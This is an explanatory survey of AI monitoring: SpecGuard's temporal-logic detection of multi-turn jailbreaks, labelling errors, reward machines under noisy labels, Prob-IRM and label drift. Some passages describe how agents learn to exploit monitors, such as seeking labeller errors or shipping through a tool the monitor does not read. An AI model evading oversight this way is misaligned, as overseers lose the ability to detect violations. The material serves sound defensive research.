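- Six describe the user's current message: whether it pursues a harmful objective, asks for practical steps, uses an evasion tactic, asks the chatbot to continue, makes a request more specific, or refers back to an earlier objective.
- Seven describe the current reply: whether it has substantive content, gives a procedure, names a specific method, makes an action feasible, contains harmful content tailored to a target, helps only in part, or effectively refuses.
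- Two describe the history: whether the conversation currently concerns a harmful objective, and whether an earlier turn established the objective that the user refers to later.

Every formula needs evidence from the reply, so a user can't set off an alarm merely by asking.

Suppose a user asks how to get into an ex-partner's email account, and the chatbot refuses. The user tells it to carry on anyway, and it lists some steps. The labels for turn 1 include *harmful* and *refusal*, and those for turn 2 include *continue*, *substance* and *procedure*. They match this formula:

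◇(harmful ∧ ○(continue ∧ help))

Here *help* is shorthand for a reply that isn't a refusal, has substance and includes at least one kind of concrete detail. The formula describes a violation of the rule, so SpecGuard raises an alarm when the formula becomes true. Four of the ten formulas concern a single turn, and the other six two neighbouring turns.

### How SpecGuard labels a turn

The labeller starts with 52 text matchers, which search the message and the reply, in English or Chinese, for features such as requests for a method, numbered steps, quantities and refusals. Each match produces a record of what the matcher found and where.

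SpecGuard then combines these records into requests. It links "go on" to an earlier objective only if that objective is still active and belongs to the same category of harm. Finally, fixed conditions determine which propositions hold. For a reply to count as detailed help, for example, the request must be a genuine request for action, and the reply must contain vocabulary from the relevant field, procedural wording and specific parameters or code. A reply that contains an effective refusal does not get the label. These conditions are meant to exclude isolated keywords and safety advice.

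SpecGuard labels the user's message before it reads the reply, and it never revises a label because of a later message. A live monitor and a later audit therefore use the same labels. The drawback is that a message labelled *harmful* at turn 1 keeps that label even if the user explains at turn 3 that the email account is their own.

Pattern matching is fast. SpecGuard processed 17,913 turns in 247 seconds without a graphics processor. Labelling the same turns with a language model would have required about 269,000 questions, one for each proposition in each turn.

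### Detection and false alarms

Li and colleagues compared SpecGuard with four guard models on two sets of multi-turn dialogues, SafeDialBench (in Chinese and English) and SafeMTData. The table shows whichever of the four had the highest F1 score in each case, which was WildGuard on the English SafeDialBench and GuardReasoner on the Chinese SafeDialBench and SafeMTData.

| Test set | Dialogues | SpecGuard: violations caught | SpecGuard: false alarms | Best guard: violations caught | Best guard: false alarms |
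|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% | 3.0% |
| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% | 0.9% |
| SafeMTData | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% | 6.5% |

The comparison favours SpecGuard, because the guards judged each exchange without seeing the earlier conversation. SafeDream, a detector that uses earlier turns, caught 91.8% of violations on SafeDialBench with 6.6% false alarms, according to its developers. SpecGuard averages 97.6% and 6.7% over the two languages. The test conditions differed, but SpecGuard's lead over detectors that use earlier turns is probably much smaller than its lead in the table.

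With the labels held fixed, the two-turn formulas caught 172 more violations in English and caused 14 more false alarms. In Chinese they caught only 25 more, because the single-turn formulas had already found nearly all the violations.

More than half the dialogues in each set are violations. If only 1 in 1,000 were violations, about one alarm in 111 would be correct at the English rates. Ordinary conversations would presumably cause fewer false alarms than SafeDialBench's harmless dialogues, many of which are probably failed attacks.

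### Errors in individual propositions

Li and colleagues prove that SpecGuard applies its formulas correctly to any labelled dialogue. They say the proof doesn't cover missing or spurious propositions and that they evaluate these separately, but the paper contains no such evaluation. Its integrity checks use 5,000 randomly generated sequences of labels, which test only the logic applied after labelling. The sensitivity and specificity of the labelling for the 15 propositions are therefore unknown.

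The dialogue-level results for English correspond to about 175 false alarms and 62 missed violations. Each alarm comes with the propositions and passages behind it, so a reviewer could read the 175 false alarms and identify the wrong label in each. Missed violations have no such record, so someone would have to label those dialogues by hand.

Requiring several propositions at once gives less protection against false positives when the propositions share evidence, as SpecGuard's do. Many findings in the user's message mark both *harmful objective* and *asks for practical steps*, and some findings in the reply mark both *substantive content* and a kind of concrete detail. One misreading of the message and one of the reply can therefore satisfy a formula that needs all four propositions. If each misreading occurred independently in 5% of turns, both would occur in 1 turn in 400, compared with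 1 in 160,000 for four independent errors at the same rate. They would coincide more often if the same misunderstood topic caused both.

### Propositions that summarise the history

SpecGuard's formulas connect only neighbouring turns. If the user asks about the weather between the refusal and "carry on", *harmful* and *continue* are two turns apart and the formula above doesn't match. A history proposition can link the two because it stays true while the earlier objective remains active.

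It can carry a mistake forward in the same way. Suppose a novelist mentions a poisoning in her plot at turn 2, and the labeller wrongly marks the conversation as concerning a harmful objective. At turn 9 she asks how a laboratory would identify the poison, and the chatbot names a method. One of the single-turn formulas requires only a harmful context, substantive content, a specific method and no refusal. If the context label is still active, the harmless reply can match this formula even though its other labels are accurate. In live use SpecGuard withholds a matching reply but keeps the labels from earlier turns, so it may block the next detailed answer as well.

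As with a false *paid*, the risk of error grows with every turn. If the labeller has a 1% chance of wrongly setting such a summary to true at each turn, the summary is wrong at turn 20 in 18% of conversations. If the labeller instead misses the turn in which the user states the objective, the summary stays false until the user states it again.

The two remedies for IPC-Trucks apply here too. The labeller can reread the whole conversation at every turn, so that a later clarification can correct the summary. Or it can label only single messages and use temporal rules to track the history, as TemporalGuard does. An operator such as ◆ ("now or at some earlier step") carries a false label forward just as far as a summary does, but a reviewer can trace the error to one message.

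### Labelling what an utterance does to a claim

*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to track which claims in a conversation still stand. The system checks whether a chatbot's next reply relies on something the speakers have given up. The model assigns each utterance one or more of eight operations: observe, hypothesise, support, undermine, revise, resolve, question, and expand awareness (raising a possibility nobody had considered). A program with fixed rules then records which claims depend on which others, and whether each is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved. A reply passes if its claim and every claim it depends on are active or resolved.

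In one test conversation, three engineers investigate failed logins and payments. One suggests that a faulty cache is causing the login errors (*hypothesise*), which makes the claim active. A colleague notices that the error code points to expired login tokens instead (*undermine*), which weakens the claim. She then rules the cache out (*revise*), and the claim becomes abandoned. If a chatbot later recommended restarting the cache to fix the logins, its reply would fail the check.

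If the model missed both *undermine* and *revise*, the recommendation would pass. If it wrongly recorded a *revise*, the system would flag every later reply that depends on the claim marked as abandoned. None of the eight operations reactivates a weakened or abandoned claim, so it counts again only if someone restates it. He and colleagues prove that the program finds every recorded dependent of a withdrawn claim, but it can't find a dependency that the model failed to record.

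They also measured how much the labelling depends on the prompt. The shortest prompt gave each operation's name and a one-line description. A longer one added full definitions, examples and rules for telling similar operations apart, such as *undermine* and *revise*. The longest also included the current status of the claims at six points. The table gives the F1 score and, in brackets, the share of turns on which every operation was correct.

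| Model | Short descriptions | Full definitions | Definitions and status of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.66 (11%) | 0.85 (54%) | 0.91 (63%) |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 (31%) | 0.74 (40%) | 0.81 (52%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 (29%) | 0.57 (26%) | 0.59 (29%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 (12%) | 0.55 (20%) | 0.65 (32%) |

Better definitions improved Claude Sonnet 4 a great deal but Qwen2.5-7B hardly at all. GPT-4o led with the short descriptions but fell behind with the longer prompts, so a comparison of labellers under one prompt may not hold under another. Even the best combination of model and prompt got at least one operation wrong on 37% of turns. These numbers are rough because they come from five runs on a 13-turn conversation that the researchers wrote. Newer models would probably do better. A model that is shown the status of the claims may also treat an earlier labelling mistake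 in that status as fact.

GPT-4o did much better on more explicit text. On ReviseQA, a benchmark that states each change to a set of premises, GPT-4o recorded a removal at 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that withdrew a relevant premise. Recording a removal is easier than getting every operation right, but the result suggests that labelling becomes harder when people don't announce that they are changing their minds.

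The benefit was also smaller in open conversation. On BEAM, a benchmark of long chats, the researchers compared how well their system and ordinary text retrieval helped to answer questions. Their system raised the average score from 0.20 to 0.25 out of 1 when the conversation had revised some of the evidence, but made no significant difference when all the evidence still stood.

### Changing only the labeller

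*RvLLM* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lets experts write rules using predicates, which are propositions with a blank, such as "x chews gum". A language model labels each predicate true, false or unknown for each person or object in a text. A program then checks these labels for contradictions with rules such as "if x is on railway premises, x does not chew gum".

Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on 304 short stories, 280 of which contained violations of Singapore's railway regulations. Each model judged the story directly and also supplied the predicates for a rule check, and the system raised an alarm if either method found a violation. Adding the rule check therefore can't reduce sensitivity or increase specificity. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, sensitivity rose from 37.0% to 87.2%, while specificity fell from 100% to 82.6%. Specificity fell for six of the 13 models, which Zhang and colleagues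 attribute mainly to wrong or incomplete predicates. Only 24 stories were harmless, so Gemini's drop amounts to about four additional false alarms.

An experiment with solutions to mathematical inequalities changed only the model that supplied the predicates, keeping the solutions and rules the same. The rules covered 15 errors in the solutions by Qwen 2.5 7B. The system caught 12 of them with DeepSeek-V3 as labeller and 5 with Qwen 2.5 32B. In a separate test on comparing numbers, Qwen 2.5 7B labelled its own answers and produced usable predicates for none of the 100 questions.

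### Two wordings, two verdicts

Different verdicts can also come from the same model if the developer changes the question. Suppose the shop's agent must not cancel an order until the customer has agreed:

(¬cancel U agreed) ∨ □¬cancel

At step 1, a customer writes that her lamp is late and that she may not need it any more, and the agent offers to cancel the order for a full refund. At step 2, she answers "That's probably best", and the agent calls the cancellation tool. A developer could reasonably ask either of these questions to label *agreed*:

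| Question to the labeller | Likely answer | Labels at step 2 | Rule after step 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the customer accepted the offer to cancel? | Yes | {agreed, cancel} | True | Satisfied |
| Has the customer clearly asked the agent to cancel? | No | {cancel} | False | Violated |

Both answers are right for the question asked, so a more capable model wouldn't remove the difference. Someone at the shop has to decide whether a hesitant yes counts as agreement. The developer can then put that decision into the prompt with a few borderline examples, much like the definitions that helped Claude Sonnet 4.

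The developer can measure how much the wording matters by running both questions on the same recorded conversations and counting the verdicts that change. Counting only the changed labels could mislead, because two wordings might give different labels on just 1% of steps but still change a large share of the verdicts if most of those steps come just before a cancellation.

### When people disagree about a label

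Readers may disagree about whether some propositions are true, even when the propositions are carefully defined. For example, a shop may want its agent to greet customers warmly, but "Hi Sam, what's up with the lamp?" may sound friendly to one reader and flippant to another.

Two employees, Ana and Ben, might label 100 greetings as warm or not warm and agree on 80. If the evaluator uses Ana's labels as the reference, Ben's accuracy is 80%, although he hasn't misread anything. A model that scores 95% against Ana's labels predicts her judgements well, but it isn't necessarily a better judge of warmth than Ben.

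No labeller can fully agree with both of them. On each of the 20 disputed greetings, its answer matches either Ana's or Ben's, so its average accuracy against the two is at most 90%. In general, if two people disagree on a share d of the cases, the limit is

1 − d/2

Even 80% agreement can be less impressive than it sounds. If Ana and Ben each call 80 of the 100 greetings warm, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

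κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If observed agreement is 0.80 and the agreement expected by chance is 0.68, chance-corrected agreement is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Even professional fact-checking organisations rate claims on different scales and have no agreed way to convert between them, according to *SoK*. Test sets for monitors also differ in what they count as a violation. SafeDialBench counts an unsafe reply, while SafeMTData counts a complete attack even if the chatbot refuses at the end. A monitor that checks for harmful help, as SpecGuard does, would lose points on SafeMTData for correctly not flagging an attack that the chatbot refused throughout.

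Evaluators often discuss disputed cases until they agree, and keep only the final label. *SoK* settled disagreements this way when classifying 121 works, and reports no agreement statistic. For a monitor's labels, it's better to keep the original answers too, so that an evaluator can report accuracy separately on the undisputed cases, where a wrong label is more likely to be a real mistake.

The shop could replace the vague proposition with a narrower one, such as "the agent greets the customer by name". Ana and Ben would rarely disagree about that, but whether a greeting includes a name doesn't determine whether it is warm. If the shop keeps the vague version, it has to decide how to treat disputed cases. In the example, Ana and Ben both call 10 greetings not warm and disagree about 20, so the 100 conversations contain 10 violations if both must object and 30 if one objection is enough.

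## Reward machines and monitors that keep labels uncertain

If a monitor accepts only true or false, the labeller must output one of them even when it is unclear whether a hesitant customer has agreed. The labeller could instead output a probability, such as 60%, that the customer has agreed, but the monitor would then need a way to combine such probabilities over many steps. Many of the experiments on this problem come from reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

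### How a reward machine pays an agent

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that pays the agent according to labelled events. At each step, the current state and the labels determine the next state and the reward. In the notation that Li and colleagues use in their 2024 paper on reward machines, these are two functions:

δ_u: U × 2^AP → U ∪ F

δ_r: U × 2^AP → ℝ

U is the set of states in which the task continues, F is the set of final states, AP is the set of atomic propositions, and ℝ is the set of real numbers. Suppose a robot has to dig up gold and bring it to a depot. The propositions are *gold* (the robot has just dug up gold) and *depot* (the robot is at the depot), and the machine works like this:

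| State | Label | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gold yet | *gold* | Has gold | 0 |
| No gold yet | *depot* | End | 0 |
| Has gold | *depot* | End | 1 |

The machine stays in its current state on any other label. A visit to the depot earns a reward of 1 or 0 depending on what happened earlier, and the state records this so that the agent doesn't have to. The rewritten formula serves the same purpose in a monitor that uses progression. The shipping rule would need three states (still in force, discharged and violated), and a developer could subtract a point whenever the machine enters the violated state.

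### Digging for gold with an unreliable labeller

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, gave the gold task to a simulated robot that couldn't distinguish gold from worthless minerals. The robot had its position on a small grid and a probability of gold for each square. Four squares contained gold. Each move deducted 0.05 points, so digging everywhere was not worthwhile. The 2024 paper repeats the task with a smaller deduction per move and two squares of iron pyrite, or fool's gold. The robot assigns one of these a 60% chance of containing gold and the other 30%.

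The papers compare three ways of turning these probabilities into a state of the reward machine.

Committing to one label means marking *gold* true if its probability is at least 50% and updating the machine as if this were certain. The robot digs at the 60% square, concludes that it has gold and goes straight to the depot, where it gets nothing.

Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each state of the machine. The new probability of a state u adds up all the ways of getting there:

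b_t(u) = Σ b_{t−1}(u′) × P(σ), over all u′ and σ with δ_u(u′, σ) = u

Here σ is a possible set of labels and P(σ) is the probability that the labeller gives it. For the state "has gold", the formula simplifies to

b_t = b_{t−1} + (1 − b_{t−1}) × p

where p is the probability of gold at the current dig. After k digs in one square, the result is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At the 30% square, the robot's belief that it has gold rises from 30% after one dig to 51% after two, 66% after three and 83% after five. The correct figure stays at 30%, because either every dig in that square produces gold or none does. The formula treats each dig as a fresh chance.

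The third method accounts for this dependence. In the gold task, it is enough to update the belief only after the first dig in each square. The robot then digs in several different squares before going to the depot, which actually improves its chances.

Both papers report that the robot with independent belief updating learned to dig repeatedly in the same square. In the 2022 experiment, the researchers also varied the size of the labeller's errors. All methods were nearly optimal when the labels were correct. Committing to one label still worked while the errors were small, but failed once an error pushed any square over the threshold. Independent updating did poorly overall, but the version that counted only the first dig was much more robust. This correction is hard to apply outside such grids because it requires a list of which observations concern the same fact.

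### A traffic light and a kitchen

Two larger tasks show that neither simple method is always better. In the first, a simulated car has to fetch a package and bring it home through a junction with a traffic light. If it crosses on red, it gets a penalty when it returns. The car has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light if it crosses in reverse. In the second, a robot has to finish three chores in a kitchen. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't see which ones are done until it enters the kitchen.

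| Task | One label per step | Independent updating | Dependence modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Digs up fool's gold and leaves | Digs repeatedly in the same squares | Digs in several squares |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the junction, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Goes in and does the chores | Wanders around outside | Goes in and does the chores |

In the 2022 paper, Li and colleagues put the chance of red at an unseen crossing at about 36%. Because this is below 50%, a labeller that must choose true or false marks "crossed on red" false every time the car reverses. Independent updating works here because the light changes between crossings, so two crossings are nearly independent. After two unseen crossings, the probability of at least one on red is 1 − 0.64², or about 59%.

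In the kitchen, the chores don't change while the robot waits outside, but independent updating gives each chore a new one-in-three chance of being done at every step. After ten steps, the computed probability is 98% that a given chore is done and about 95% that all three are. The correct figure for all three is under 4%. The robot that commits to one label does better because it marks every chore as not done. This is wrong for a third of the chores, but it gives the robot a reason to go in and look.

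For tasks like these, Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the reward machine's state directly from everything the agent had observed. In the 2024 experiments, agents using this method learned about as fast and performed about as well as agents with perfect labels. An agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress on any task. The reward machine therefore still helped when labels were noisy, provided that the agent handled the dependence between labels.

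Li and colleagues also tried GPT-4o as a labeller for the traffic light, asking it for the colour of the cell the car was in. On recorded runs, it was nearly as useful as a model trained on correct labels. This shows that a general model can supply the labels, but they didn't use GPT-4o in the experiments where agents learned to act.

### The same mistake in the shipping rule

A monitor for the shipping rule could keep a probability for each of its three states. Suppose the customer claims to have paid, the labeller gives *paid* a probability of 10% at each of the next six steps, and the agent ships the lamp at the sixth. If the monitor treats the labels as independent, the probability that the rule is still in force after five steps is 0.9^5, or 59%. The probability of a violation at the sixth step is 0.9^6, or 53%.

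The correct answer is 90% if the scores are accurate. Since *paid* stays true once the customer has paid, its probability at the dispatch step already covers the earlier steps. If the shop raises an alarm at 80%, the probabilistic monitor misses this violation. A simpler monitor that converts each score to true or false at a 50% threshold would mark *paid* false six times and report the violation.

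The rewritten rule □(ship → paid) avoids the problem. Only the dispatch step affects the result, so the monitor calculates a 90% probability of a violation even if it treats the steps as independent. The order of the calculation therefore matters even for two formulas that agree on every correctly labelled run.

Independent updating also can't correct a mistaken belief. Suppose the labeller gives *paid* a probability of 50% at one step. At the next, the payment service reports that the customer's card has been declined all along, so the probability drops to zero. The monitor still assigns a 50% probability to the rule having been discharged, because no transition leads out of that state. Li and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that, when the agent observes only part of its environment, independent updating can fail however good the labeller's probabilities are. Committing to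 one label can fail in the same circumstances. A model that predicts the machine's state directly can in principle predict it correctly, because it can revise its estimate of what happened earlier.

For a monitor, this would mean training a model to read the conversation and estimate whether the shipping rule is in force, discharged or violated. Such a model gives up some of the advantages of separating labels from logic, because it serves only one rule, whereas a labeller for *paid* can serve any rule that mentions payment. Li and colleagues also warn that some transitions may be too rare in the training data for the model to learn. In a shop where 1 run in 1,000 breaks the rule, violations would be such a case.

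### When an agent learns to use the errors

Training taught the robot to dig five times at the 30% square, which makes its behaviour different from an ordinary labelling error. An occasional error affects only some runs, but an agent that benefits from an error will seek it out.

The robot received the true rewards during training, so it got no reward for gold it did not have. The likely cause is how it estimated the value of its actions. The 2024 paper describes this estimate as a sum over the machine's states, each weighted by the probability the robot assigned to it. Digging raised the probability of "has gold", a state with a higher value, so the estimate rose even when digging achieved nothing.

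The car that reverses through a red light exploits a different weakness by avoiding the observation that would expose the violation, rather than by raising a wrong belief. An agent in a shop could do something similar if its developers trained it against a monitor that reads only the standard dispatch tool. Shipping through a tool the labeller doesn't recognise would avoid the penalty as effectively as complying with the rule, and might take fewer steps.

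More training data for the labeller doesn't necessarily help. In the traffic light and kitchen tasks, Li and colleagues kept retraining the labelling models on data from the agent's current behaviour, so the models saw the situations that the agent had learned to seek out. The failures persisted because more data can't reveal the colour of a light that the camera doesn't show, or make the chance of a clean kitchen grow with time. The remedies were to represent the uncertainty in the traffic light task and the dependence in the kitchen task.

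Agents can also learn to reduce uncertainty. In a fourth task, a robot car had to touch a pillar of a given colour, and the labeller was least certain when the car was almost close enough to touch it. On recorded random runs, only the method that modelled dependence tracked the task accurately, but agents trained with any of the three methods solved the task. According to Li and colleagues, an agent could drive closer to the pillar until the label was clear.

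Developers therefore can't rely on a labeller's error rates on ordinary runs to predict its error rates once an agent has trained against it. An evaluator would have to measure the error rates again on runs by the trained agent, using reference labels that the agent can't influence.

### Prob-IRM learns the machine as well

Li and colleagues gave their agents a finished reward machine. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) presents Prob-IRM, which learns the reward machine from noisy labels while the agent learns to act.

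Their test environment is an office on a grid of 108 squares. In the simplest task, the agent has to fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decorations. A sensor for each proposition reports whether it is true, and Prob-IRM turns each report into a probability with Bayes' rule. The extended version of the work, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, includes a worked example. Two of the 108 squares have a coffee machine, and the sensor has a sensitivity and specificity of 99%. If the sensor reports coffee, the probability that there really is coffee is

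(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) = 0.65

Because coffee is so rare, about a third of the sensor's positive reports are wrong.

Prob-IRM then learns a machine in four steps:

1. It records a run as a sequence of probabilities and draws several definite versions of it. A label with a probability of 65% appears in about 65% of the versions.
2. It notes whether the run reached the goal, failed or remained unfinished. The method assumes that the agent knows this outcome for certain.
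3. A logic-learning program called ILASP searches for a machine that explains the outcomes. It adds the length of the machine to the penalties for the versions that the machine gets wrong, and looks for the lowest total. A version that came up often carries a larger penalty, so the program can ignore a rare one that is probably a sensor error.
4. The agent trains with the new machine. If the machine's predictions fit the known outcomes too poorly, Prob-IRM learns another one.

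In the 2024 tests, agents with learned reward machines often did as well as agents with handmade ones. The exceptions were the noisiest version of a task with both coffee and mail, and the two noisiest versions of a task with four places to visit in order. When all the sensors were noisy, the method worked reliably only if a positive report had at least about a 75% chance of being correct. At 50%, the program didn't finish within 24 hours.

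The 2026 version uses neural networks and also handles continuous movement, in a task where the agent has to touch coloured balls in a certain order. At the noise levels that Parac and colleagues tested, it solved all three ball tasks and all the office tasks except the hardest one at the highest noise level, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. An older method that also learns reward machines, but assumes that labels are correct, did much worse as noise increased. This comparison is good evidence that a learner should take labelling errors into account. In the test with the most realistic labels, however, the researchers replaced the simulated sensors with trained classifiers, and agents fell short of the best possible performance with both the learned and the handmade machine.

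Both versions of Prob-IRM use independent belief updating, so small errors can build up into a belief that the task is finished. An office run could last up to 500 steps, and the program ended it once its belief in a final state reached 50%. If each step adds a 0.2% chance that the machine has reached its accepting state, the total passes 50% after 347 steps. Parac and colleagues found that, with all sensors noisy, the learned machine did better than the handmade one, even though the handmade one was correct. In the handmade machine, false reports of coffee and the office at the same step could complete the task, while the learned machine accumulated such errors more slowly.

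Prob-IRM's reward scheme makes this more of a concern. At each step, the agent's reward is the rise in the belief that it has succeeded minus the rise in the belief that it has failed, so an agent could get reward by raising the first belief without doing the task. Parac and colleagues describe runs that ended too early, but not an agent that caused this deliberately.

A shop usually knows its rule, so it has less need to learn one. Prob-IRM's approach could be useful if auditors had marked many conversations as compliant or not without writing down a formula. The auditors' decisions would have to be as reliable as the outcomes in these experiments.

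### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

A single probability doesn't show how much evidence there is behind it. Subjective LTL, a temporal logic from 2026, addresses this by giving each label a belief, a disbelief and an uncertainty, which add up to 1. Such a triple is called an opinion in subjective logic, an older theory by Audun Jøsang. With r observations for a proposition and s against it, the numbers are

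belief = r / (r + s + W)

disbelief = s / (r + s + W)

uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

The prior weight W determines how quickly evidence replaces uncertainty, and its usual value is 2. The base rate a is the probability that one would assume without any evidence, and it fills in the uncertain part:

expected probability = belief + a × uncertainty

Suppose eight observations support *paid* and two count against it, with a base rate of 0.5. Belief is 8/12, or 0.67, and disbelief and uncertainty are each 2/12, or 0.17. The expected probability is 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.17, or 0.75.

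A labeller with no observations and a base rate of 0.75 would give the same probability, but with an uncertainty of 1. In that case, it makes sense for the shop to query the payment service before the agent ships anything. With 800 observations for and 266 against, the probability would again be about 0.75, and more evidence of the same kind would hardly change it.

The calculation requires independent observations. A developer might ask a language model ten times whether the customer has paid and count eight answers of "yes" and two of "no". Asking a hundred times and getting the same proportions would reduce the calculated uncertainty from 0.17 to 0.02. But all hundred answers come from one model reading one conversation, so they mostly show how consistent the model is. Ten separate sources, such as the payment service, the bank and the order database, would justify much more confidence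 than ten answers from one model.

To join two opinions about independent propositions with "and", subjective logic multiplies their expected probabilities. If the opinion above applied at each of five steps, a rule that p must always hold would have an expected probability of 0.75^5, or about 24%. If all five opinions concern one unchanging fact, the correct figure is still 75%. An opinion records the uncertainty of each label better than a plain probability does, but it doesn't account for dependence between steps.

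### Labels with four values

Another approach is to allow more truth values without any probabilities. In the 1970s, the logician Nuel Belnap proposed four values for a computer that receives information from several sources: true, false, neither and both. "Neither" means that no source has anything on the proposition, and "both" means that the sources contradict each other. For the rule □(ship → paid), a monitor could treat a dispatch as follows:

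| Evidence about the payment | Value of *paid* | Result at dispatch |
|---|---|---|
| Payment service reports "confirmed" | True | Compliant |
| Payment service reports "declined" | False | Violation |
| No reply from the payment service | Neither | Undecided; repeat the query |
| Payment service reports "confirmed", bank reports a reversal | Both | Undecided; a person compares the records |

A labeller with two values would mark *paid* false in the third case, and its result in the fourth would depend on which source it used. For Ferrando and Malvone's rover, the value "neither" would distinguish a failed sensor from an absence of radiation.

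These four values describe the evidence for a label, whereas the four-valued verdicts in the paper by Kauffman and colleagues describe a rule's status so far. A later reply can settle an open complaint, but more steps may not supply a missing payment record. If a monitor reported both as "undecided", the reviewer wouldn't know whether to wait or to look for the record.

### ShieldAgent puts weights on the rules

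Uncertainty can also come from the rules instead of the labels. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) describes a guard that extracts rules from policy documents, groups them by the actions they apply to, and gives each rule a weight. Before the protected agent acts, the guard collects evidence for the relevant propositions and calculates the probability that the action is safe.

The calculation follows a standard model in which the probability of a situation is proportional to e^w, where w is the sum of the weights of the rules it satisfies. If two situations differ only in whether they satisfy a rule with a weight of 2, the one that satisfies it is e², or about 7.4, times as probable. With a weight of 0.5, the factor is about 1.6. A rule that the guard extracted from a vague paragraph can therefore affect the result less than an explicit ban.

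ShieldAgent detected 90.1% of the violations on a benchmark of about 3,000 agent runs. This result is for the whole system, including its tools and its choice of rules, so it doesn't show how much the weights contributed. Weights also don't protect against a wrong label. If the guard mistakenly marks *paid* true, a rule against shipping unpaid orders is satisfied whatever its weight.

### Should the monitor receive a score or an answer?

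The main argument for graded labels is that Boolean labels discard information. At a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "true", and later stages of the monitor cannot recover the difference. For the car that reverses through the junction, thresholding turned a 36% risk into "no risk" at every crossing. A threshold can also be hard to choose. In a test where Prob-IRM's sensors gave each detected proposition a probability of 0.8, Parać and colleagues found that agents learned well with a threshold of 0.7 and learned nothing with 0.9. Belief updating required no such threshold for the labels.

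However, Boolean labels have the advantage of removing small probabilities before they can add up. Suppose *paid* is false and the labeller gives it a probability of 1% at every step. With a threshold of 0.5, all the labels are right and the rule stays in force. If the monitor instead treats the steps as independent and updates on each probability, after 50 steps it computes a probability of about 39% that the rule has been discharged. In the 2022 gold experiment, committing to one label also worked as long as the errors were small.

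Graded labels also depend on calibrated scores. Guard models tend to be overconfident, so a monitor that multiplied their scores would produce a probability that looks precise but is unreliable. A Boolean monitor doesn't need accurate probabilities, because a developer can choose its threshold by testing.

Graded labels do not remove the need for a threshold either. The agent either ships the lamp or doesn't, so someone must decide how probable a violation has to be before the monitor blocks the dispatch. This threshold is applied later than with Boolean labels and to the whole rule, so the shop can set it by weighing the harm of shipping an unpaid lamp against the harm of delaying a shipment. With Boolean labels, the shop would have to translate those harms into a threshold for each proposition.

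The shop can use two thresholds and leave the cases between them undecided. In the earlier example of eight conversations with scores for *paid*, a single threshold of 0.7 gave one false positive and one missed case. If the labeller outputs "true" only at 0.9 or above and "false" only below 0.4, it makes no errors but leaves four of the eight conversations undecided. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the shop handles those four. If the agent can query the payment service again, resolving the doubt takes a few seconds. If each case goes to a human reviewer, the shop may not have enough staff, and reviewers who see too many routine cases may start approving them without reading.

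The experiments support graded labels most clearly when the monitor also models how the labels depend on one another. When it can't, a Boolean label may well be safer than a probability that the monitor combines wrongly. For the shipping rule, the shop can get most of the benefit without such a model. It can use □(ship → paid), keep the score for *paid* until the agent tries to ship, and query the payment service if the score is in the middle range.

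## Labels whose meaning changes over time

A prompt or threshold that the shop has tested for *paid* can stop working even if nobody touches the rule. Semantic drift of this type has three sources:

- The labeller changes, because a vendor updates the model behind it or a developer edits its prompt.
- The outputs change, because the agent gets a new model, tool or style. The instalment loans that the payment service reports as "confirmed" are an example.
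- The criteria change, because the people who define the label revise their view of what counts.

### A drop in sensitivity that looks like progress

Suppose the shop forbids its agent from misstating the refund policy, and the agent misstates it in 5% of conversations. The labeller detects 95% of these cases and never flags a correct statement. Out of 10,000 conversations in a month, 500 contain a violation and the monitor reports 475, or 4.75%.

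The vendor then updates the labeller's model, and its sensitivity falls to 80%. The agent behaves as before, but the monitor now reports 400 violations, or 4%. Reported violations have fallen by about 16%, which looks like an improvement, but missed violations have risen from 25 to 100. A significance test wouldn't expose the mistake. It would correctly detect a fall in the reported rate, since the difference of 75 reports is about 2.6 times its standard error.

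The drop in sensitivity can also hide an increase in misstatements. If the agent began to misstate the policy in 5.9% of conversations, the rate reported with the less sensitive labeller would still be about 4.75%, and the shop would see no change.

### When the labeller changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One test asked whether each of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 labelled almost every number composite and missed 488 of the 500 primes, so its sensitivity as a labeller for "this number is prime" was about 2%. The prompt asked both versions of GPT-4 to reason step by step, but the June version mostly skipped the reasoning, and the average answer shrank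 from 638 characters to 4.

A change in a model's output format can damage labels as much as a change in its judgement. When asked to answer "yes" or "no" in square brackets, GPT-4 complied in 99.5% of cases in March and 0.5% in June, because the June version capitalised the first letter. A monitor whose code looked for "[yes]" would then have marked nearly every proposition false.

Accuracy alone can understate how many labels change between versions of a model. GPT-4's accuracy on medical exam questions fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, because the new version corrected some mistakes and made others. Some variation is random. GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between the March and June versions, compared with 2.8% when researchers ran the March version twice and 7.0% when they ran the June version twice. A developer comparing two versions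 therefore needs repeated runs of the same version as a baseline.

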